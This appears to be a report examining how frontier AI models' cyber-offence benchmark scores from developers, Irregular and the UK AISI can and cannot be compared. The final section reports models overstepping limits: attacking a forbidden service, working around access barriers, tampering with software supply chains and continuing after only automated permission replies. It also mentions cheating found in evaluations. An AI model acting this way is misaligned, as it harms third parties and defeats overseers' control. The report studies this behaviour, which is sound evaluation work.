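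A token limit lowers a score only if the model was still making progress when it ran out. AISI allowed GPT-5.5 up to 50 million tokens per attempt on short tasks and 100 million on cyber ranges, and found that performance was still improving at those limits. A rival model given a tenth as many tokens would look weaker than it is. In contrast, Epoch AI compares a GPT-4o result with a limit of 10 million tokens to other models' results with a limit of 100 million, because GPT-4o, a much older model, had stopped improving long before it reached its limit. Readers can tell whether a limit lowered a score only if the developer shows how the score changes with the number of tokens allowed.

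The number of attempts also affects the budget. OpenAI reports SRE-Bench at both pass@1 and pass@4, and its pass@4 token count includes all four attempts, so readers can see the total used. At pass@4, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%, with Astra using about a quarter as many output tokens. Token counts are harder to compare across companies because each developer divides text into tokens in its own way, so a million tokens from one model may contain more text than a million from another.

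The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does within those limits. In an early version of the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI replaced single scores with curves showing performance at several effort levels. The curves are more informative, but if a rival's card has only one number, it may be unclear which point to compare it with. Choosing the highest point favours OpenAI unless the rival also ran its model at maximum effort. Product versions complicate comparison further. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with a setting that runs more computation in parallel, so OpenAI sometimes tests it separately.

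### Refusals, graders and checkpoints

Safeguards can reduce a strong model's score to zero. On RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra refused every one, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). Astra was running under Daybreak Blue, the access OpenAI gives to approved defenders. On an earlier set of high-risk security requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% and GPT-5.6 Sol under Daybreak Blue completed 2%, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*. These figures show what each product will do for a given customer, so they can't be used to compare how skilled the models are.

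When a model refuses only some tasks, its score depends on how the developer counts the refusals. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 tasks and solves 45 of the other 60. It scores 45% if refusals count as failures, 75% if they are left out, and 85% if they count as successes. OpenAI counts refusals as successes in its biology tests to get an upper bound, and SecureBio leaves them out. If one developer counts refusals as successes and another counts them as failures, two equally able models could score 40 points apart.

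An outsider who tests a public product may get answers from a model other than the one named. Help Net Security reports that when Claude Fable 5.2 blocks a cyber request, Anthropic sends the customer an answer from the older Opus 4.8. A score obtained this way would mix results from the two models. Anthropic avoided a similar mismatch in its own comparison of Mythos 5.2 with Opus 5.5 by disabling Opus's safeguards.

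Graders differ mostly in how they treat a model that succeeds in an unintended way. CyberGym gives the model a description of an old flaw in a program and asks for an input that crashes the program. The crash counts only if the same input doesn't crash the patched version, which should show that the model triggered the described flaw. Epoch AI thinks the prompt doesn't make this requirement clear. It notes that the best models crash the program more than 95% of the time if any crash counts, and considers the benchmark essentially saturated.

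Machine Heart presents GPT-5.5-Cyber's 85.6% on CyberGym as a win over Anthropic's Mythos 5, which scored 83.8%. The gap is about 27 of the 1,507 tasks. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the tasks, or roughly 75, have descriptions too vague to identify the flaw. A slightly different prompt or some luck on the vague tasks could easily account for the whole gap.

OpenAI's change to the SEC-bench Pro grader, described earlier, was larger. That benchmark has 183 confirmed flaws in V8 and SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. The public grader runs the model's attack on the vulnerable program, a version with only the target flaw patched, and the newest version, then tries to trace the attack to the right source files. OpenAI says errors in the tracing limited how high scores could go, so the new grader probably gave Astra a higher score than the public one would have. An equally good model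 scored with the public grader would be at a disadvantage.

Much of the confusion over Mythos Preview arose because real scores under that name came from different checkpoints. Some evaluators tested an early version that was about as good as GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks, and people concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI found that the version Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger. The problem also arises with models already on sale. When OpenAI compares a new model with its older ones, it tests recent versions of the older models, so their scores may differ from those in the cards published at their launch.

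### How developers come to use the same setup

A benchmark usually has an official version and a leaderboard. Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level CTFs from four competitions, has a leaderboard column for "unguided" results, where the model gets no hints about intermediate steps. A developer's unguided, single-attempt score can be compared fairly well with the others in that column. OpenAI's move towards the public ExploitBench metric has the same advantage. But scores on a leaderboard can still differ in any test conditions its rules don't specify, and a benchmark may no longer be very useful by the time everyone agrees on how to run it. Mythos Preview had essentially saturated both Cybench and CyberGym by June 2026.

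Developers also send corrections to the people who maintain a benchmark, as OpenAI did with its SEC-bench Pro grader. If the maintainers adopt the change, every later score can use it, but earlier published scores still follow the old rules. The only full solution is to rerun or regrade the older models. Epoch AI's data include one such revision, made when Anthropic published a new CyberGym figure of 74% for Opus 4.6 in the card for that model's successor and Epoch AI replaced the older number.

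Developers sometimes work with a benchmark's creators before publishing their scores. OpenAI says researchers at the University of California, Berkeley created ExploitGym in collaboration with OpenAI and other leading developers, and Anthropic says it worked with the researchers behind both ExploitBench and ExploitGym. This probably helps the companies run the tests in similar ways. It also gives them some influence over the tests that will measure their models, so the scores may be more comparable but the tests less independent. Public tasks and graders limit that risk because outsiders can check them for bias towards one company.

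Shared software can standardize many of the smaller details of a test. Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI, lets an evaluator specify in code the tasks, the steps and tools the model may use, and the grading, and it logs each run. Two teams that exchange this code are less likely to differ by accident than two that each build a harness from a written description. They can still choose different token limits, effort levels or checkpoints, so two scores aren't necessarily comparable just because both tests used Inspect.

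National institutes have tried running tests together, as in the joint exercise on Cybench and Intercode described earlier. That exercise was easier to arrange because the models were openly available, so any participant could run them. To repeat it with closed models from rival companies, each company would have to give all the institutes the same checkpoint, with the same safeguards, for long enough to finish the tests.

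Epoch AI also simply asked Irregular, which confirmed that CyScenarioBench scores are comparable between developers, although they appear in different companies' cards. Few readers can do that, so it would help if each card included a sentence on whether its scores are comparable with other developers'.

### ExploitBench at OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published system cards two days apart, both with results on ExploitBench. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on this benchmark and on ExploitGym. OpenAI reports 100% on ExploitBench for Astra. Each company's comparison with its own earlier model is fairly easy to trust if it ran both models the same way, but comparing Astra with a Mythos model requires going through the checklist.

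OpenAI had already made such a comparison when it launched GPT-5.6 Sol, calling the model "competitive with Mythos Preview" on ExploitBench while using about a third of the output tokens. OpenAI probably didn't run Mythos Preview itself, because Anthropic had released it only to selected partners. It probably took the Mythos Preview score from the benchmark's website, where Epoch AI found its figures for the April version of that model. Epoch AI could download the full runs for the other models it included, but not for Mythos Preview.

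The table compares OpenAI's description of its Astra test with Epoch AI's description of the Mythos Preview figures.

| Condition | Astra | Mythos Preview | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 41 V8 flaws | 41 V8 flaws | Yes |
| Metric | Distinct flags pooled across attempts | Mean flags reached on each flaw | Apparently not |
| Attempts per flaw | Five | Not stated | Unknown |
| Harness | OpenAI's own systems | Not stated | Unknown |
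| Token budget | Not stated | Not stated | Unknown |
| Reasoning effort | Several levels, with 100% even at the lowest | Not stated | Unknown |
| Safeguards and refusals | Not stated | Not stated | Unknown |
| Grader | The benchmark's 16 flags | The benchmark's 16 flags | Yes |
| Checkpoint | "Astra" | April version | Partly named for both |

The difference in metric could have a large effect on scores. A model that achieves arbitrary code execution in half its attempts at every flaw, and stops at the same eight flags in the other half, would score about 98% if five attempts were pooled and 75% if they were averaged, a difference of 23 points. Without the individual runs for Mythos Preview, an outsider can't recalculate its score by OpenAI's method.

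The claim about GPT-5.6 Sol's token use is also hard to check, because it depends on how the two companies' tokens compare and on whether Mythos Preview needed all the tokens it used. A model that reaches its best result early and then keeps working will look inefficient if the count includes the whole run.

Astra's perfect score is a further problem because, even with every condition matched, it shows only that Astra did at least as well as the rival on these 41 flaws. OpenAI also suspects that contamination inflated the score. ExploitGym leaves more room to separate the models, since Astra scored 42.4% there, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. Epoch AI scales its ExploitGym results, assuming from an estimate by the benchmark's creators that only about 65% of the original 898 flaws allow arbitrary code execution. Anyone comparing Astra's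 42.4% with an Anthropic score should check that neither company has scaled its result in this way and that both used the version with 869 tasks and no package installation.

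## Irregular's tests on models from several developers

Many of the differences between developers' scores would disappear if one outside firm ran the same private test on every model. Irregular comes closest to doing this because it works for several rival developers. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have scores on CyScenarioBench, one of its tests.

### How CyScenarioBench works

According to Irregular's working draft *CyScenarioBench*, each scenario starts from a real cyber incident. Irregular's staff work out the attackers' decisions and constraints, then lay these out as an *attack tree*, a diagram of possible routes to a goal in which each step has conditions the attacker must meet first. For example, stealing a file might require an administrator's password, which the attacker could get by tricking an employee or by searching a machine they already control. Irregular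 then builds a new simulated organisation around the tree and keeps it private to prevent contamination.

The simulated organisations have employees, some warier than others, and monitoring tools that react to the attacker. In some scenarios, the model has to find login details in a meeting recording.

Epoch AI describes the score as the share of runs that a model completes in full. A run that gets through nine steps out of ten counts the same as one that fails at the first, so the score is very sensitive to small changes in reliability. If an attack has ten steps and any failure ends it, a model with an 88% chance of success at each step will finish about 28% of its runs, and one with a 95% chance will finish about 60%. The effect is weaker in real attacks, where a model can often back up and try another route, but a doubled score still needn't mean anything close to doubled skill.

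Irregular acknowledges several gaps. A simulation can't fully reproduce the defences and human behaviour of a live company, and Irregular's tools for tracking how small errors build up over a long attack are still coarse. The benchmark doesn't yet properly cover several copies of a model working together, which is how OpenAI ran Astra in its browser test. Irregular also hasn't fully explored how sampling settings affect the results. It argues that a model able to run these attacks could guide a beginner through one. That is plausible, but a model's average success rate when working alone doesn't measure how well it can guide a beginner.

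### The published scores

When Irregular first announced its scenario tests, no model had solved any of them. The table gives the scores that followed.

| Model | Average success rate | Reported | Who ran the test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 0% | By June 2026 | Not stated | Google's safety report, via Epoch AI |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 0% | By June 2026 | Not stated | Meta's safety report, via Epoch AI |
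| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 16.6% | June 2026 | Not stated | Anthropic's launch post for Mythos 5, via Epoch AI |
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 29.2% | June 2026 | Not stated | The same post, via Epoch AI |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 36.7% | June 2026 | Not stated | The same post, via Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | About 25% | Mid-2026 | Irregular | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 28% | Mid-2026 | Irregular | OpenAI |
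| GPT-5.6 Sol, reported again | 27% | September 2026 | Irregular | Irregular |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% | September 2026 | Irregular | Irregular |

The evidence is best for the OpenAI models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and OpenAI's system card both report that Sol averaged 28% and solved 7 of 11 scenarios at least once. Irregular tested Sol without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies to the released model. The table's GPT-5.5 figure is inferred from OpenAI's later remark that Sol scored about three points higher, because Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model beat GPT-5.4 but gives no percentages.

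For the other developers, Epoch AI's list gives each score and its source document, but not who ran the test. Irregular has written that OpenAI and Anthropic use its tests to assess their own models, so Anthropic may have run some of these tests itself. Google's report labels the test only as a "v2" third-party benchmark, which Epoch AI identifies as CyScenarioBench.

The two zeros are stronger evidence of low capability if each model had many attempts. If Google's model had ten attempts at each of ten scenarios, a hundred failures would make a true average success rate much above 3% implausible. With one attempt at each, a model with a 25% chance on every scenario would still score zero about 6% of the time. Both zeros also come from models older than Astra, so they are a poor guide to how Google and Meta compare with OpenAI now.

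### What Irregular's assurance covers

In June 2026, before the results for Sol and Astra, Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that scores are comparable between developers. This presumably means that Irregular used the same scoring rule for every developer, on tasks of about the same difficulty.

In November, Anthropic's launch page for Claude Mythos 5.2 added a footnote about CyScenarioBench: "each lab's scores are based on unique tasks." This seems to mean that OpenAI's models were tested on different scenarios from Anthropic's. If so, Astra's 59% and Mythos 5's 36.7% are results from two different tests.

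The two statements could both be true. Irregular may have introduced separate task sets after June, or it may give each developer different scenarios that it judges to be equally hard. Keeping the sets separate makes sense because a developer may see the tasks when an evaluator runs them on its model. If those tasks leaked into training data, only that developer's set would be spoiled.

But an assurance that two sets of scenarios are equally hard is much weaker than an assurance that they are the same set. The assurance of equal difficulty also comes from the firm that sells the test. Readers can't check which scenarios each model faced, how many attempts it had, or whether every model had the same harness and token budget.

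### How much a gap in scores means

The number of scenarios also changed, from the 11 that OpenAI reported for Sol in mid-2026 to the 10 that Irregular reported for Astra in September. If a model never solved the missing scenario, dropping it multiplies that model's average by 11/10. Mythos 5's 36.7% would then become 40.4% with no change in the model. Conversely, Astra's 59% would fall to 53.6% if Irregular added a scenario that Astra always failed.

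Dropping a scenario that Sol never solved would have raised its average from 28% to 30.8%, but its September figure is 27%, which suggests that Irregular made some other change. If Irregular removed one scenario and kept the other results, Sol must have solved the removed one about 38% of the time. Irregular may equally have run Sol again or replaced other scenarios.

With so few scenarios, small gaps between models are weak evidence. Mythos 5 leads Mythos Preview by 7.5 points. If both models faced the same ten scenarios, that whole gap could come from a single scenario on which the success rate rose from 10% to 85%.

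It could also be due to chance. Suppose each model had ten attempts at each of ten scenarios, and its success rates on individual scenarios had a standard deviation of 35 points, as in the earlier example. The difference between the two averages would have a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus nine points, even if the claim covered only those ten scenarios. Fewer attempts would widen the margin.

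The Anthropic footnote matters for interpreting Astra's lead of about 22 points over Mythos 5. Under the same assumptions, the margin of error is again about nine points if both models faced the same scenarios, so Astra was clearly better at them. If each model faced a different set of ten scenarios drawn at random from a common pool, the margin of error grows to about 32 points, and one company may have had an easier set. Careful matching of the sets would reduce this margin, but nobody outside Irregular can say by how much.

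Astra's 32-point lead over Sol is much safer evidence. Irregular reported the two scores together, for two models from the same developer, and the gap is far larger than chance on ten scenarios would explain. Astra seems to have improved on Sol in range and reliability. It solved nine scenarios at least once and succeeded in about 66% of its attempts on them, while Sol's mid-2026 results work out at about 44% on the seven it solved.

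### Judging difficulty with SOLVE

If models from different developers are tested on different scenarios, comparing their results depends on how well Irregular can judge each scenario's difficulty. Its tool for this, SOLVE, rates how hard software flaws are to find and exploit. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes an extension that covers whole attacks. Irregular says it has already used SOLVE+ to score its own scenarios.

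The people who design a test score it before any model attempts it. The scale normally runs from 0 to 10 and refers to human skill: a newcomer to security research should manage anything below 4, while a 9 calls for top-level skill. For SOLVE+, the designers split the scenario into steps and rate each on up to five abilities, including reconnaissance, avoiding detection and deceiving people. They rate planning once for the whole scenario. If the *n* steps have scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and planning has a score of *P*, the scenario's score is

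*P*/5 + ln(exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ) − (*n* − 1)).

A similar formula combines the abilities within a step. Because of the exponentials, the hardest part counts most, so abilities rated 3.0 and 1.9 combine to only 3.2. Many modest steps can still combine to a much higher score. When Irregular scored a published re-creation of attacks by APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russian intelligence, no step rated above 3.4, but the whole scenario scored 5.4.

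Irregular calls the scale subjective and tries to limit this with written descriptions for each score and a review by colleagues. It also warns that two scenarios with the same total can require quite different abilities, which is a problem for anyone using SOLVE+ to match task sets. One set might depend mostly on exploiting software and another on deceiving employees, and a model that was good only at exploiting software would look much stronger on the first set.

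### FrontierCyber and predicted difficulty

FrontierCyber offers some evidence on how well Irregular can predict what will be hard for models. Irregular builds each challenge from a real system, a fixed goal and a fixed starting position. In one challenge, the model starts inside an app with no special permissions on a physical phone and has to get a file out of the phone's Downloads folder. Irregular plants no flaw, suggests no route, and uses a hidden string to confirm success.

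Nobody knows in advance how to solve such a challenge, or whether anyone can, so Irregular has to estimate its difficulty. It considers factors such as how much scrutiny the code has had, how strong the defences are and how many flaws an attacker would probably need to combine. It then sorts the challenges into four difficulty bands and checks the estimates against how models perform.

The table combines the counts that OpenAI published for mid-2026 with the September results from Irregular.

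| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.5, mid-2026 | Sol, mid-2026 | Sol, September | Astra, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 of 44 (7%) | 5 of 44 (11%) | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 5 of 80 (6%) | 10 of 77 (13%) | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 3 of 69 (4%) | 4 of 67 (6%) | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 | 0% | 0% |
| All | 11 of 205 (5%) | 19 of 197 (10%) | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

In September both models solved Hard challenges more often than Medium ones. Astra's nine-point difference could be due to chance. If the two bands were equally hard and about as large as in mid-2026, a difference at least that big would occur about a quarter of the time. Sol's result adds little evidence because both models attempted the same challenges. The results are therefore not strong evidence that the Hard band is easier than the Medium band, but they also show no sign that it is harder.

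Irregular says the predicted score for a single challenge can be wrong, and that readers should look at the whole suite. But each of these bands contains dozens of challenges, so random errors in individual predictions would blur the difference between two bands without usually reversing it. One possible explanation is that the estimates track what slows down human researchers, who may struggle with different things from a model. In mid-2026 both Sol and GPT-5.5 did worse on Hard than on Medium, so the challenges may also have changed since then.

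The Elite label has been a more reliable guide to difficulty, since no model in the table has solved an Elite challenge. There are few Elite challenges, but Astra would very probably have solved at least one if they had been no harder for it than the Hard ones.

This shows that experts can judge difficulty carefully and still fail to predict which tasks a model will solve. It doesn't show that Irregular has matched its CyScenarioBench sets badly, because FrontierCyber and SOLVE+ use different scoring methods, but no outsider can see the CyScenarioBench results that would reveal such a mistake.

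### Comparing two models on FrontierCyber

The comparison between Astra and Sol avoids this problem because both attempted the same *snapshot*, a fixed version of the challenges and their scoring rules. Astra solved 52 more challenges than Sol. A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance between equally good models, even in the least favourable case, where Astra failed every challenge that Sol solved.

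That calculation may be wrong to treat the challenges as separate, because Irregular combines the same systems with different goals, and exploiting a single flaw might solve several challenges. Not every success is a new discovery, either. Some challenges deliberately use old software with known flaws, and Irregular's report on Astra doesn't give the number of these among the 86.

Comparing results from different snapshots can be badly misleading. Sol solved 10% of the challenges in mid-2026 and 15% in September, after the challenge set had changed. Comparing Astra's September result with Sol's earlier one would make Astra's success rate look almost four times as high as Sol's, when it was about two and a half times as high on the same snapshot. Even within the mid-2026 results, the totals for Sol and GPT-5.5 differ because some devices weren't available for every run.

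In one run, Irregular asked Sol to escape from a restricted software environment. The model read the software's public development history and noticed a fix added 55 minutes before the test began. It guessed that the installed version still had a security flaw, and it had a working exploit within five hours of the fix. Users had to wait another four days for a release containing the fix. An hour's difference in timing may have mattered, because a model tested before the fix was added wouldn't have had the same clue.

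### The Atomic suite

The Atomic suite tests individual skills with 22 tasks that Irregular rates as medium or hard. They cover attacks on simulated networks, finding and exploiting flaws, and evading security software. In its description of the tasks, Irregular says it wrote most of them itself and uses SOLVE scores to divide them into difficulty levels. The model has a limited number of interactions and succeeds if a hidden string appears in its commands or output. The table gives average success rates from Irregular's reports on Sol and Astra.

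| Skill | GPT-5.5, mid-2026 | Sol, mid-2026 | Sol, September | Astra, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 100% | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 92% | 91% | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 54% | 56% | 51% | 52% |

Astra averaged 100% on the tasks for two of the three skills, but on evasion it scored about the same as the older models. GPT-5.5 and Sol each solved all 22 tasks at least once, while Astra solved only 20, so the two it failed must have been evasion tasks. Irregular doesn't explain why Astra failed tasks that weaker models had solved. Astra may have refused them or had fewer attempts.

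Sol's scores on the same named tests fell by four to six points between the two reports. This could be due to chance, a change in the harness or a later version of Sol. OpenAI raises the last possibility for the comparison scores in the Astra card. The drop is larger than Sol's three-point lead over GPT-5.5 on CyScenarioBench.

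## Government institutes' tests on rival developers' models

AISI, the UK government's institute, runs rival developers' models on the same tasks and cyber ranges, and usually states the number of attempts and the token budget. Irregular may give each developer's models different scenarios, and its report on Astra omits both figures. In April 2026 AISI published results for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and then for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which gave outsiders a fairly direct comparison of two competing models, although several of the published results later changed.

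### How AISI tests a model

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI has 95 CTF tasks in four tiers of difficulty: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. For recent models, the scores in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* are averages over five runs. Each run can use up to 2.5 million tokens on the two easier tiers and 50 million on the two harder ones.

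AISI had two ranges for testing longer attacks as of May 2026. The Last Ones has 32 steps, from exploring a corporate network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. Cooling Tower imitates an industrial site, with both ordinary IT systems and the *operational technology* that controls machinery.

A model can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt on a range. Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten attempts at The Last Ones with that limit. Four somewhat older models each had only five, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had at most 10 million tokens per attempt, so comparisons with the older models are less reliable. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both still making progress when they reached the limit.

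In both ranges, the model starts with access to a network that nobody is defending, and it is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. Finishing a range is good evidence that a model can attack a small, badly defended company once it is inside, but AISI said it could not tell from these tests whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended one.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Because Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, few outsiders could check how strong it was. AISI used its own tasks to test the model rather than rerunning Anthropic's tests, so the evaluation is a robustness assessment in the Frontier Model Forum's sense.

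AISI's results supported the view that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier models. It succeeded 73% of the time on expert CTF tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish all 32 steps of The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for most of its lead over Opus 4.6 in average steps. They contributed 96 of about 220 steps, so the other seven attempts averaged roughly 18, slightly more than Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview seems to have been much better at finishing the attack on its best runs, but only slightly better on the rest.

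The model did not complete the Cooling Tower range. AISI cautioned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range.

By 30 April, AISI had published results for GPT-5.5 on the same tests. GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% ± 8.0 on the expert tasks, compared with 68.6% ± 8.7 for Mythos Preview. It also finished the cyber range The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that it was the second model to finish the range.

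The gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on the expert tasks is tiny. The pass@5 scores given earlier from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card are consistent with a tier of 21 tasks, since GPT-5.5's 90.5% is 19 out of 21 and GPT-5.4's 71.4% is 15 out of 21. If each model attempted each task five times, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 75 of its 105 attempts and Mythos Preview in 72.

OpenAI's card gives AISI's margin of error for GPT-5.5's average on expert tasks as ± 15.9 points, about twice the ± 8.0 in the later result. The larger figure appears to be a 95% margin and the smaller one a single *standard error*, which covers the true value only about two-thirds of the time. A reader who took ± 8.0 for a 95% margin would think the result was about twice as precise as it was.

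AISI could not separate the two models on its longest tasks either. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete 80% of the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It also capped every attempt at 2.5 million tokens so it could compare models from different years.

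Only six of these tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the cap. The models had reached the limit of what the suite could measure. Both models were well above AISI's earlier trend, in which the time horizon doubled every 4.7 months, but AISI said it was too early to tell whether progress had become permanently faster.

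These results made it hard to argue that Mythos Preview was far ahead of other models. The Decoder reports that AISI saw the models' cyber skills as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in areas such as programming and autonomy. If that is right, restricting one model delays the spread of these skills only briefly, because other developers' models will gain them without special training for hacking.

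Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, pointed out that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos Preview but already available to everyone. Ordinary customers did not quite have access to the ability that AISI measured, however, because they had to use GPT-5.5 with its safeguards on. OpenAI had given AISI a checkpoint with reduced refusals as well as one representative of the launch version.

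### A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview

In May 2026, AISI reported results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. It also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 had failed to solve that range, according to OpenAI's card.

Anthropic's model was therefore ahead again, but the evidence is weaker than the doubled count suggests. Six successes in ten against three in ten is the same split as in the earlier worked example, and two equally good models would show a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The completions of Cooling Tower are some further evidence of improvement. If the older checkpoint also had ten attempts there and failed them all, the newer checkpoint succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts across the two ranges and the older one in 3 of 20. Chance alone would produce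 a gap at least that large about 8% of the time, so a real improvement is likely but not certain.

AISI concluded that a model's abilities can jump substantially between versions, without a new model release. This is consistent with Epoch AI's finding, described earlier, that the version Anthropic's partners received was much stronger than an early one. In May, people could have cited AISI accurately to claim either that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview or that it did not.

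### Figures that changed

The newer checkpoint explains two of the changes in AISI's results. The others are harder to account for.

| Result | First figure | Later figures | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Newer checkpoint |
| Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower | Not completed | 3 of 10 | Newer checkpoint |
| Mythos Preview on expert tasks | 73% | 68.6% | Not established |
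| GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10, then 3 of 10 | Not established |
| GPT-5.5 on expert tasks | 66.7% | 71.4% | Not established |

The first figures for GPT-5.5 come from OpenAI's card of 23 April, which summarised AISI's work. AISI reported 2 in 10 in its own results a week later and 3 in 10 in a May post. Neither OpenAI's card nor AISI's May post explains the increase.

The three counts could come from three separate batches of ten attempts. A model with a steady 20% success rate would finish exactly once in ten attempts 27% of the time, twice 30% of the time and three times 20% of the time, so seeing all three counts would not be surprising. But if AISI was describing the same ten attempts each time, it must have changed its scoring or replaced some runs. AISI could also have tested a different checkpoint. How much to trust the final figure depends on which explanation is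 correct.

The changes in the expert scores are also hard to explain. If there were 105 attempts, Mythos Preview went from 77 successes (73%) to 72, and GPT-5.5 went from 70 to 75. Each change is the size that would result from one task flipping in all five runs. Making the tasks harder for every model can't explain both changes, because GPT-5.5's score rose. The newer Mythos checkpoint is also an unlikely explanation for the drop, since AISI found it stronger at cyber tasks.

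These small changes reversed the ranking. In OpenAI's card, GPT-5.5 had the second-highest average success rate on expert tasks among the models AISI had tested, presumably behind Mythos Preview at 73%. In the document published a week later, it ranked first. The margins of error are too wide for either order to mean much, but a headline about which model "leads" could depend on which document its author had read.

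Besides chance and revisions, cheating may also have affected the scores. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Readers of these figures would want to know how many successes AISI checked by hand and whether it removed any.

A short change log would resolve most of the confusion. AISI could list each figure it revises, with the checkpoint, the date of the runs and the reason for the change. OpenAI already dates and briefly describes its corrections to its Astra card.

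### Results on Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported the first results on Zero Energy, the hardened range described earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut another short.

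GPT-6.2 Astra solved this range in all 12 attempts, so its true success rate is probably between 76% and 100% (95% Wilson interval). It was also faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security gives a median of 15.4 hours for the newer model, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

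The test was easier than AISI intended because an error in the network's configuration let the models reach protected internal services directly, without first breaking into its external machines. The models still had no login details, but AISI said they had in effect started from "assumed compromise". It plans to correct the error and to test separate starting points inside and outside the network.

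AISI had also switched off one of the Windows protections because it did not work well inside the simulation, and the software lacked security updates issued from September 2026 onwards. OpenAI's safeguards were off too. These conditions limit what anyone can conclude about real companies, but they do little to undermine the comparison between the models if Sol faced the same conditions, because Sol then failed despite having the same accidental advantage.

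The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped review the range's security design. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* says the tests show that the two OpenAI models are far better than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That may be true, but the results don't establish it. AISI's April figures for Mythos Preview come from The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, and the only models it named in the Zero Energy results are OpenAI's. A comparison would require testing a Mythos model on Zero Energy, preferably a recent one, since Anthropic had released several stronger models by December.

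### Whether GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope

A cyber evaluator may also want to know whether a model attacks only authorised targets. A very capable model could do well or badly on this, because it is a question about behaviour. AISI and OpenAI both tested Astra for this in 2026, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

OpenAI says in the Astra card that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In one test, which used a selection of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, OpenAI planted a second copy of the flag in a nearby service that the model had no permission to attack, then checked whether the model tried to get it. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden service in 55.4% of runs. Astra did so in none, and solved the real task in 1.3%.

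In another test, a model doing office work ran into a barrier such as an access error. Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, and serious misbehaviour was flagged in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's.

In a different kind of test, AISI set up a difficult mock cyber exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet, so Astra could not reach any real system. AISI then looked for *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will use.

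According to OpenAI's summary in the card, Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access. When AISI made it clearer that the internet was off limits, the count fell to 2 of 500. Astra often considered whether an action was in scope and then went ahead anyway. It also frequently asked for permission, but sometimes continued after receiving only an automated reply.

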